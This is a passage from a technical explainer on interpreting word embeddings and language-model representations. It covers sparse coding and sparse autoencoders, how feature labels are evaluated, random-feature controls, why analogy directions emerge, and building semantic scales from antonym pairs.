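The 57% is far above the near-chance scores that Subramanian and colleagues found for raw axes. One likely reason is that Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 highest-variance dimensions from each of four embeddings, whereas Subramanian and colleagues later tested every raw axis. They also tested randomly chosen features from this sparse coding method, and people did only slightly better on those than on raw GloVe axes. Sparse coding evidently produces some readable features, but the 71% probably overstates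 how readable a typical feature is.

### The SPINE autoencoder

Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each word. An autoencoder instead learns one formula, the encoder, that computes the weights of any word directly, and a second formula, the decoder, that rebuilds the vector from them. In SPINE, the encoder multiplies the word vector by a matrix, adds a constant for each feature, and cuts off the results below 0 and above 1. Training adds random noise to the input and minimises the sum of three losses:

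- The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between a word's original vector and its rebuilt one.
- The average sparsity loss looks at each feature's mean value over all words. If the mean is above 0.15, the loss is the square of the excess.
- The partial sparsity loss adds up z(1 − z) for every value z. It is zero when z is 0 or 1 and largest when z is 0.5.

The third loss, partial sparsity loss, is necessary because a feature can satisfy the second without being sparse. Across 100 words, a feature's mean is 0.15 whether every word has the value 0.15 or 15 words have the value 1 and the rest have 0. The partial sparsity loss is 12.75 in the first case and zero in the second. Adding it made the vectors 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error. It also makes SPINE better suited to categories than to matters of degree, because it pushes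 values towards 0 or 1.

Subramanian and colleagues settled on 1,000 features. With 500, the features were harder to read. With 2,000 or more, they were easier to read, but the vectors did much worse on tasks such as classifying text. In the extreme case, where every word had its own feature, each feature would be perfectly clear, but the vector for "horse" would be no more similar to the vector for "donkey" than to the one for "parliament".

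The choice of settings may also help explain why SPINE did so much better than sparse coding with human judges. Faruqui and colleagues chose the sparse coding settings that scored best on a word-similarity test, while Subramanian and colleagues chose the SPINE settings whose features had the most coherent top words, as long as the reconstruction error stayed below a limit.

### Sparse autoencoders today

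Researchers now mainly use sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of language models. These autoencoders have much larger dictionaries, often with 32 times as many features as the vectors have dimensions. Many replace SPINE's sparsity losses with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK keeps k values per input on average, so a complicated passage can use more features than a simple one.

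In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) applied BatchTopK to SimLM, a search model that assigns one vector to each query or passage. They trained on about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. To test the features, they gave the language model GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that activated a feature most strongly and one that did not activate it, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

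| average number of features per text | odd passage found | variance lost | search score with rebuilt vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 86% | 19% | 0.328 |
| 48 | 83% | 16% | 0.338 |
| 64 | 81% | 15% | 0.347 |
| 128 | 76% | 11% | 0.371 |

The original vectors had a search score of 0.411, where a higher score means the right passage ranks nearer the top. In a trade-off similar to SPINE's, allowing each text more features preserves more information but makes the individual features less clear.

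Language models also contain something very close to a word embedding. Each token has a fixed output vector, and the model scores how well the token fits as the next one by taking the dot product of this vector with its internal state. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) fitted sparse dictionaries to these vectors in four models, three from the Pythia family and OLMo-2-7B. Each dictionary covered the whole vocabulary at 32 points during training. Each token's weights came from one code shared across these points, while each feature's direction and strength could change, so the same feature could be followed throughout training.

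On average, a token used 1.2% to 2.3% of the features at any one point, and the dictionaries captured 81% to 92% of the variance. Principal component analysis needed far more components to fit the Pythia vectors equally well. In Pythia, the vectors reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Word categories such as animals also became detectable around this time. However, the classifiers that detected them were trained on the vectors, not the features, so this result isn't evidence that the features match those categories.

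The strongest evidence about the features concerns grammar, where a very small part of the dictionary was responsible for distinguishing singular from plural verbs. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers took internal states from early in Pythia-1B's training and scored them with the dictionary's version of the final output vectors. This gave the right verb form 90% of the time. They then chose eight features using half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. Removing those eight lowered accuracy to 49%, about chance, while removing eight comparable random features left it at 93%. Using only the eight chosen features gave 94%.

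### Naming a feature and testing the name

Features, like components, come without names. With a few hundred features, a person can read the top words of each and write a label. For tens of thousands, researchers show a language model examples on which a feature is strong, sometimes with examples on which it is weak, and ask what the strong examples have in common.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a common method to score such names. GPT-4o-mini named each feature with a short description based on up to 15 of its strongest examples. A second copy of the model then used only this description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the feature. The name's score is the share of correct predictions. Half of the texts activated the feature, so guessing would score about 50%. For a word embedding, the same test would use words that were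 not used to choose the name.

A label can score well even if it is much too broad. Suppose a feature is active only for birds, but its label is "animals". The label still gets 99 out of 100 words right if only one of the 50 inactive words is an animal, but it gets only 50 right if all the inactive words are mammals and fish. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for labels along these lines. It treats selected examples as weak support and correct predictions on unseen examples as moderate support. Stronger support comes from testing the label on difficult negative examples and showing that it doesn't fit similar features equally well.

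A low score is also ambiguous. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that these scores depend on both the clarity of the feature and the quality of its description, so a clear feature can score low because the language model described it badly. Intrusion tests avoid this problem because they don't need a description.

Park, Kim and Ko tested whether people could use the features' names. Annotators saw the names and strengths of a passage's features and picked the correct passage out of ten 94% of the time. The other nine passages were random, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough. The experiment also did not compare the features with a simple list of keywords.

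A different approach uses features that already have names. In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2020) built a dictionary from the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words and 11 grammatical directions, such as the average of all nouns. The entry for "carbon" begins with 0.79 × nitrogen and includes 0.3 × fossil, 0.13 × wood and 0.073 × greenhouse. With about 20 features per word, accuracy on analogies fell from 88% to 20%, though a classifier of film reviews did slightly better than with the original vectors. Even these names can mislead. The words with the highest values on "shall" were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so the feature seems to represent a formal, old-fashioned tone more than the verb.

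### Different runs find different features

If a dictionary listed the real building blocks of a space, retraining it should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those using the λ penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space but not a complete list of what the model uses.

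Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and to predict text. The others had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of spelling or form. Some unstable features also covered the same small region of the space in every run but divided it differently. For example, if a property needs a plane, many pairs of directions can describe that plane equally well.

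A larger dictionary may split a "bird" feature into songbirds, seabirds and poultry, and there is no single correct way to divide it. Lamsiyah and colleagues also discuss absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a general one. A "penguin" feature might carry the information that penguins are birds and leave the "bird" feature at zero for that word, so a zero doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the information.

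As with ICA components, it makes sense to keep only the features that recur across runs, though a recurring feature can still have the wrong name.

### How well random features score

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores require learned features. They trained ordinary autoencoders on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the feature directions were random and fixed. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, so training could adjust the threshold at which each feature responded but not the direction it responded to.

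The version with limited movement came close to normal training. It captured 79% of the variance instead of 85%, and its names scored 0.88 instead of 0.90. However, a limit of 0.8 on the cosine with the random start still allows a lot of learning. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can stay within the limit and have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting point.

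The fully random versions are a better control. With fixed random directions, the variance captured fell to 58%, and the score fell from at least 0.72 to about 0.6 on a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others. But fixed random directions did as well as trained ones at detecting a concept such as sentiment with a single feature (both scored 0.70, where chance is 0.50). With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one is likely to match almost any concept by luck.

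The random encoder is the relevant control for names, because a name describes when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. Only about 30% of features with a random encoder had names scoring above 0.7, while the average score under normal training was 0.90. The naming score therefore distinguishes learned encoders from random ones, even though many features with a random encoder also got a plausible name.

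In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings, autoencoders trained on models with random weights got naming scores similar to those for trained models. Text itself has structure, and a feature that responds to one particular word can exist in an untrained network. A high average score therefore does not prove that a feature reflects something the model learned.

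A dictionary can also rebuild the vectors fairly well from the wrong features, and it is especially likely to miss rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial vectors with 100 dimensions, generated from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three types captured about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the real features; BatchTopK found only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types captured about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

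Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* supports this criticism. It audits the standard set of quality measures and recommends abandoning two of them.

### Concepts that are not lines

A feature is a single direction, which suits a property that a word has to a greater or lesser degree. Some properties instead form curves or surfaces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the days of the week form a circle, while colours lie on a curved surface along which both hue and lightness vary. These shapes affect the model's predictions. Moving its internal vector gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the predictions gradually too.

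A dictionary can represent such a circle in two ways. It can use a few features that span the circle's plane, so that their combined values give the position on the circle, but no single feature has an obvious name. Or it can use a separate feature for each small stretch, such as one day. Those features are easy to name, but a list of seven separate days doesn't show that Sunday is followed by Monday. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two, with many overlapping features for the same shape, some narrow and some broad. A property that lies on a straight line can also be split up. A dictionary might divide size into separate features for tiny, medium and huge things, and a reader could easily miss that they belong to one scale.

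Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of features that tend to occur together or exclude one another, and interpret each group as a whole. Huang and Hahn search for whole subspaces without using a dictionary of features. Their method rotates the space and divides the new axes into blocks, choosing the rotation that brings each vector as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every block. If a block contains one property with a limited set of values, many vectors will be nearly identical within that block.

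To test the blocks, they replaced the contents of one block at a time in GPT-2 Small with those from a different text, and measured whether the effect of changing one piece of information was concentrated in a single block. On a scale where higher means more concentrated, their method averaged 0.71, while principal components reached at most 0.38. The model's own axes again did no better than random ones, with both scoring 0.21. These results support the view that some information has its own subspace.

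### When a dictionary is worth building

Much of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders comes from using them for different purposes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that the disappointing results mostly concern concepts the researcher chose in advance. In one set of 113 classification tasks, for example, a classifier using sparse features did no better than one using the model's original vectors. This is unsurprising, because the features come from those vectors and lose some of their information. Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are mainly useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to specify, such as what makes people click on a headline.

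The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which covers work up to October 2026, takes a similar position. It separates four claims that are easy to confuse: that a dictionary has found the real features, that their names are accurate, that the model uses them in its computation, and that they help with a task. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. In one comparison it reports, steering a model's output language scored 84.5 with a direction computed from the model's original vectors and 42.3 with sparse features, although the two methods also acted on different layers.

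The survey recommends starting with a classifier trained on labelled examples when the target property is already known. Someone who wants to know whether a word embedding records size can likewise start by training a classifier on words for large and small things. A dictionary of sparse features is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know which properties to look for.

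## Why differences between words point in consistent directions

A reader looking for a particular property, such as gender or size, can start with pairs of words that differ in it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives the step from "man" to "woman". In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that this step resembles the one from "king" to "queen". Every scale built from opposite words relies on this regularity. If each pair had its own unrelated step, the step from "small" to "large" could not be used to estimate the sizes of other things.

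### The analogy test and its flaw

Researchers usually demonstrate the regularity with analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Write a and a* for the first pair, b for the third word and b* for the right answer. The program computes

b + (a* − a)

and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, GloVe solved 75% of the analogies in the original test but less than 30% in a larger one called BATS.

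Most versions of the test forbid the three input words as answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) lifted this rule for word2vec, which then returned b in 93% of cases and a* in 5%. Its typical answer to the question above would therefore be "king".

Even with the rule, a correct answer may depend little on the step. The standard method solved 60% of Linzen's analogies, while ignoring the first pair and answering with the nearest neighbour of b solved 24%. For plurals, this shortcut solved 70%, and taking the step in the wrong direction solved 45%, because a noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour. Reversing the question changes only the sign of the step, but it lowered accuracy on common capitals from 90% for finding the country from the capital to 53% for finding the capital from the country.

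A little algebra shows why b usually wins. Let p = a* − a and q = b* − b, and suppose that all word vectors have length 1. The right answer beats b if b + p has a larger dot product with b* than with b. The difference between those two products is

(b + p)·(b* − b) = p·q − (1 − b·b*) = p·q − |q|²/2

so p·q must be more than half the squared length of q. If the two steps are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5, which means that they must point within 60 degrees of each other.

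In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) measured these cosines for word2vec on BATS, a dataset of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The average was 0.30 for inflections such as plurals, 0.20 for facts such as capitals, and 0.16 for derived words such as adverbs made from adjectives. The average for steps between random words was 0.00, so related steps do share a direction. But their averages are well below 0.5, which is not close enough for the unrestricted analogy test.

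Part of this agreement arises because similar words are grouped together. If countries lie in one region and capitals in another, the step from France to Beijing will resemble the step from China to Paris, although neither pairs a country with its own capital. Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the second words within each relation. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that the cosine between two real steps is higher than the cosine between two shuffled steps, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

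| | word2vec, input words forbidden | word2vec, input words allowed | word2vec, pairing consistency | GloVe, input words forbidden | GloVe, input words allowed | GloVe, pairing consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inflections | 69% | 10% | 0.85 | 65% | 22% | 0.86 |
| derived words | 16% | 1% | 0.68 | 17% | 2% | 0.71 |
| facts | 20% | 20% | 0.56 | 28% | 12% | 0.62 |
| synonyms, antonyms and similar | 6% | 1% | 0.54 | 8% | 1% | 0.55 |

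(Word2vec's score for facts doesn't fall when input words are allowed, probably because some of those pairs share an answer, which the usual rule forbids.)

So the regularity is real for grammar, weaker for facts, and barely detectable for synonyms and antonyms. The low score for antonyms doesn't count against scales, because "hot" and "cold" differ in a different property from "small" and "large", and there is no reason to expect their steps to be parallel. A scale that averages several steps also doesn't need the words to be paired correctly, only a shared direction from one group to the other.

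### Words as lists of attributes

One explanation for shared directions uses the co-occurrence ratios that GloVe is based on. Suppose that for every context word c, the ratio of its frequency near "queen" to its frequency near "king" equals the ratio of its frequency near "woman" to its frequency near "man". In an ideal word2vec embedding, the logarithms of these ratios are (queen − king)·c and (woman − man)·c. Since these are equal for every c, queen − king and woman − man are the same vector. But this doesn't explain why the ratios should match, and it assumes the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table of word pairs.

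*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) addresses both points with a simple model of language. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. In the simplest version, each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1, and how often two words occur together is multiplied by 1 + s if they agree on the attribute and by 1 − s if they differ.

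Take four words and two attributes, royalty with strength 0.5 and gender with strength 0.2. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ in gender, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance. The full table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

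An eigenvector of this table is a list of four numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For example, the list (−1, 1, −1, 1), which records gender, becomes (−0.8, 0.8, −0.8, 0.8), so its eigenvalue is 0.8. The best embedding with K numbers per word uses the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled to length 1 and then multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue:

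| | same for all | royalty | gender | royalty × gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eigenvalue | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| man | 1 | −0.71 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1 | −0.71 | 0.45 | −0.32 |
| king | 1 | 0.71 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| queen | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Royalty and gender each have their own eigenvector, even though the procedure uses no labels for either. This happens because each entry in the four-word table is a factor for royalty multiplied by a factor for gender. The table is therefore the Kronecker product of two smaller tables, one per attribute, and its eigenvectors are products of the smaller tables' eigenvectors. The same holds for any number of attributes.

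### How many dimensions it takes

With two numbers per word, "man" and "woman" have the same vector, and so do "king" and "queen", because those numbers don't capture gender. With three, subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (0, 0, 0.89), and subtracting "king" from "queen" gives the same result, so the analogy is exact. Adding a fourth number changes the differences to (0, 0, 0.89, −0.63) and (0, 0, 0.89, 0.63), and the cosine between them drops from 1 to 0.33.

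With more attributes, the combination of two strong attributes can outrank a single weak one. If two attributes have strengths 0.9 and 0.8, their combination has a strength of 0.72, the product of the two, and ranks above a single attribute with strength 0.3. An embedding of limited size may then include the combination and leave out the weaker attribute.

Taking logarithms solves this problem because it turns the product 1.5 × 0.8 into the sum log 1.5 + log 0.8. Each attribute then adds its own term to the table, and the combinations have eigenvalues of exactly zero. Korchinski and colleagues prove that analogies hold exactly in the logarithmic table, whatever the attributes' strengths, once the embedding has enough dimensions for all of them. This result is relevant to word2vec and GloVe, which both fit logarithms. On a Wikipedia table for 10,000 words, embeddings built from the logarithms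 also solved more analogies than those built from the raw values, and their accuracy rose with the number of dimensions before levelling off.

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves the training of a close approximation to word2vec and finds that the model learns the eigenvectors one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. In the attribute model, this means that a weak attribute needs both more dimensions and longer training than a strong one.

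### Noise, missing words and missing pairs

Real counts don't follow the model exactly, but its structure can withstand a lot of noise. The eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, while those of random noise grow only with the square root of that number. In simulations with eight attributes and 256 words, analogies still worked when noise multiplied or divided a typical entry by two or three. With this noise, extra dimensions made the results worse, because once the embedding included all the attributes, each further dimension added only noise.

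The model also assumes that every combination of attributes has a word, which is not true of any language. Korchinski and colleagues therefore deleted 85% of the words at random in a version with 12 attributes. This removed about 98% of the table, but accuracy remained excellent. The proof requires only that the remaining words far outnumber the attributes and that the gaps are random. Real gaps are not random, since most nouns have no feminine counterpart. A variant of the model gives each attribute a third, neutral value for such words, and the direction between the other two values remains.

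The model also explains a 2020 finding that analogies persist even after researchers remove every sentence in which a pair such as "king" and "queen" occurs together. In a table for 256 words, removing all the pairs that differ only in gender changes 256 of 65,536 cells. The gender direction hardly moves because it depends on how masculine and feminine words differ across all the remaining contexts. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted these pairs from the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell only slightly.

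### Why newer models have such directions too

Language models learn from whole passages instead of word pairs, but similar explanations apply. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, again describe words by yes-or-no concepts. They show that if the predicted odds of a concept don't depend on the other concepts, the steps that change that concept are parallel, at least in part of the space. Gradient descent is a second reason. When a context makes the gender clear, the model must separate "queen" from "king" and "woman" from "man" using the same context vectors. If those vectors are held fixed, separating either pair is the same classification problem, so training turns both steps towards the same solution.

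For next-word prediction, the table that matters, according to Zhao and Thrampoulidis, records which words ever follow which contexts, with each column's average subtracted. In a toy language about animals and plants, the table's strongest component separated the two groups, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The model learned the strongest components first, as word2vec does. On simplified samples of real text, however, single components were usually uninterpretable. Meaningful groups, such as past-tense verbs or months, appeared only when they combined the signs of five to seven components. Their theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as words, but real models have fewer.

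Differences between words can point in consistent directions even when the individual components can't be interpreted. If royalty and gender had equal strengths in the four-word example, a program might return two components that each mix royalty with gender, as happens with principal components of equal variance. The step from "man" to "woman" would still equal the step from "king" to "queen".

How parallel the steps become during training is the subject of Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?* They solved a simplified network that learns about objects with two properties, shape and colour. The cosine between the shape step for red objects and the shape step for blue ones is

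(1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

where ν is the eigenvalue of the combination, shape × colour, divided by that of shape. The same formula fits the four words. For gender, ν is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which gives the cosine of 0.33 found above. After long training, ν settles at the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the targets, so the steps become exactly parallel if either is free of the combination. Before that, the cosine can rise above its final value and fall back. The smaller the starting weights, the higher it rises and the longer it stays there.

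Nonlinear functions between layers make the differences between paired words less parallel. Yang and colleagues proved this for two common types of function and tested it on the language model Gemma 4 E2B, using 18 concepts, such as translation from English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. Removing one nonlinear function just before the measurement made the differences more parallel for all 18 concepts. The exact solutions cover only two yes-or-no concepts, but image networks that violated several assumptions behaved in qualitatively similar ways.

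Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, instead base their explanation on the transformer architecture. Transformers read out their internal vectors through linear maps, and they prove that any feature such a map can decode must lie in the same subspace in every context. As a check, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output layer. It reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear classifier could recover only about 20% of the answers from its internal vectors. The theorem assumes that a linear map can decode the feature, so it doesn't show which concepts can be decoded this way.

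### Which concepts get a direction

None of these theories implies that a direction will line up with an axis. The four-word embedding has a gender column only because its axes lie along the eigenvectors, and almost any rotation would spread gender over several columns.

The attribute model also starts from a list of attributes but does not specify which human concepts belong on it. Words with several senses, such as "bank", don't fit a single list, and an attribute that applies only within a category is not independent of that category. Some concepts are not yes-or-no. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words whose co-occurrence depends only on how far apart they are in time or space. They proved that, under this condition, months form a closed loop and years form a rippled curve, even in simple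 word embeddings. A linear formula can still estimate the year, but the first component alone gives a crude estimate, which becomes more precise as the formula combines more components.

The studies that Lee and colleagues survey found linear directions in language models for gender, plurals and the relation between countries and capitals. They found none for the relation between parts and wholes, or for relations that rarely occur in text, such as the one between a company and its chief executive.

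A researcher who tests for one concept can miss a direction that exists for a closely related one. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black from white pieces with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from those of the opponent.

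## Building a scale from opposite words

A pair of opposites gives a first estimate of the direction for a property. If "small" and "large" differ mainly in size, the vector from "small" to "large" points roughly in the direction of increasing size and can serve as a scale for other words. Psychologists have worked with opposites since the 1950s, when Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words such as "love" on seven-point scales between two contrasting words. With an embedding, researchers can compute similar scores from text. They call this method semantic projection and the words at the two ends of the scale seed words.

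### From seed words to scores

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose seed words for both ends, ideally several pairs.
2. In each pair, subtract the vector at the low end from the vector at the high end.
3. Average the differences.
4. Divide the average by its length, which gives a direction of length 1.
5. Score any other word by the dot product of its vector with this direction.

In the rotated table of the four animals, suppose "small" has the vector (−1.4, −0.2) and "large" has (−0.2, 1.4). Subtracting "small" from "large" gives (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), the size direction of the rotated table.

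| | rotated vector | score on the small–large scale | dot product with "large" alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mouse | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | −3 |
| horse | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0 |
| tiger | (−1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| elephant | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2 |

"Large" alone ranks the tiger above the elephant, because the vector for "large" also has a danger component. Before the rotation, "small" was (−1, 1) and "large" was (1, 1), so subtracting "small" from "large" cancels the danger they share, and the resulting scale gives the original sizes.

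Opposite words have much in common. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, point out that "rich" is probably close to words about poverty, because people mention money when they discuss either. A word near "rich" may therefore only be about money. Subtracting the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich" removes much of this shared topic.

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, built a scale of affluence from pairs such as rich–poor, priceless–worthless and prosperous–bankrupt. "Golf" and "tennis" fell towards the rich end and "boxing" towards the poor end, while "baseball" and "basketball" were close to zero.

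Kozlowski and colleagues first scaled every word vector to length 1, so their scores are cosines. This scaling can change how the words rank. The animals' cosines with the size direction are −0.89 for the mouse, 0.71 for the horse, 0.45 for the tiger and 1 for the elephant. The horse ranks above the tiger although they are the same size, because the tiger's danger makes its vector longer. The cosine measures a word's size relative to the length of its vector, while the dot product measures size alone.

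### One pair or many

The choice of word pair can greatly affect a scale's accuracy. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, took ten positive and ten negative words and built a scale from each of the 100 possible pairs. They tested how often a positive word from a published list scored higher than a negative one, where guessing would give 50%. The average pair reached 78.2%, happy–evil 67.2%, and good–bad, the best pair, 92.4%. A scale built from all 20 words reached 92.2%, and building it doesn't require a list of test words to find the best pair.

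Averaging helps because the peculiarities of individual pairs partly cancel. Suppose that every difference has length 1 and combines a step that all pairs share with a remainder of its own, and that the remainders are at right angles to one another and to the shared step. If any two differences have the cosine c, the average of n differences has the cosine

√(nc / (1 + (n − 1)c))

with the shared direction. text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a guide to a software package, uses eight pairs of words for soft and hard things, such as supple–tough and pliable–rigid. Their average c is 0.17. Under these assumptions, one pair would have a cosine of only 0.41 with the shared direction, but the average of all eight would have 0.79.

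Averaging over more pairs can't remove an unwanted difference that all the pairs share. If every seed word for "large" is also more formal than its partner, the scale will partly measure formality.

More seed words don't always help. An and colleagues also built scales from the highest- and lowest-rated words in two sentiment lists, but these reached only 77.8% and 67.5%. Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each word in a single pair raised the average from 78.2% to 80.6% and the worst result from 67.2% to just over 71%. But neighbours can bring in the wrong sense of a word. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, give the example of a scale from "green" to "experienced", where the neighbours of "green" include "red" but not "inexperienced". They took synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet instead.

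### Averages and principal components

When both ends have the same number of seed words, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/n) Σ bᵢ

Averaging the differences between paired words gives the same result as subtracting the average of one end's words from the average of the other's, so the words don't need to be correctly paired. The subtraction also works when one end has more words than the other. Pairing does matter if each difference is first scaled to length 1 to keep a pair with an unusually long difference from dominating the scale.

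Another method, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender in 2016, takes the first principal component of the differences. This can fail where an average succeeds. Suppose two pairs chosen for a size scale have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), where the first number is size and the second is danger. The average is (1, 0), which is pure size. The first principal component is the direction with the largest sum of squared projections, and squaring removes the signs, so the danger values no longer cancel. The sum is 2 for size and 8 for danger, so the first principal component is danger.

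An advantage of applying principal component analysis to the differences between paired words is that it shows whether a single direction is enough. If the first component accounts for much more of the variance than the second, the differences are roughly parallel. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, tested this on embeddings trained on *New York Times* articles. With gender pairs such as man/woman and he/she, the first component clearly dominated, but it no longer did after they shuffled which words were paired. With pairs for social class, however, shuffling increased the first component's share of the variance.

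Grammar may explain this result. Shuffling can turn the pairs rich–poor and richest–poorest into rich–poorest and richest–poor. Both new differences contain the step between an adjective and its superlative, but with opposite signs, like danger in the example above. The principal component may then capture this step, so a dominant component does not prove that the scale measures the intended property.

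With hundreds of labelled words, a researcher can train a classifier and use its direction as the scale. In *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, Dufter and Schütze (2019) compared a linear classifier with their own method, DensRay, which looks for a direction that keeps words with the same label close together and words with different labels far apart. On eight tests of sentiment and concreteness, the classifier's scores for new words had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the correct scores, and DensRay's had 0.58. They did not test a simple average, so the experiment doesn't show how much either method improves on one.

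### Hundreds of scales at once

A researcher who doesn't know which properties matter can build many scales and see on which ones a word scores highest. SemAxis does this with 732 antonym pairs from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. An and colleagues removed pairs that nearly duplicated others, such as empower–forbid when the list already had empower–prohibit. They also asked crowdworkers whether the two words were opposites, which eliminated pairs such as "have" and "has". Finally, they dropped scales that were too similar to others. The absolute cosine between two remaining scales averages 0.062, slightly above the 0.046 expected of random directions in 300 dimensions.

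SemAxis computes each score separately. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, instead use antonyms as a complete new set of coordinates. They take the differences d₁, d₂ and so on from 1,468 antonym pairs and look for numbers that rebuild the word vector w:

w = e₁d₁ + e₂d₂ + …

As in sparse coding, many sets of numbers would work, and POLAR chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares.

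These coordinates are not semantic projections. In the original animal table, the step from "small" to "large" is (2, 0). Suppose that the step from "tame" to "fierce" is (1, 1), because fierce animals tend to be larger. The tiger, (1, 2), is then

−0.5 × (2, 0) + 2 × (1, 1)

The tiger has a negative coordinate on the small–large scale, although its size is above zero. The two steps towards "fierce" add more size than the tiger has, and the negative coordinate subtracts the excess. A POLAR coordinate therefore depends on which other scales are in the set and can't be read as a score for the property in its name.

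When the number of word pairs is close to the 300 dimensions of the original embedding, some of the differences between opposite words are nearly combinations of others, and the coordinates become unreliable. Mathew and colleagues left this range out of their results.

With all 1,468 pairs of opposites, accuracy on eight classification and analogy tests ranged from 4.8% lower to 4.6% higher than with the original vectors. This is weak evidence that the new coordinates are meaningful, because coordinates built from the same number of random word pairs would normally preserve the information just as well.

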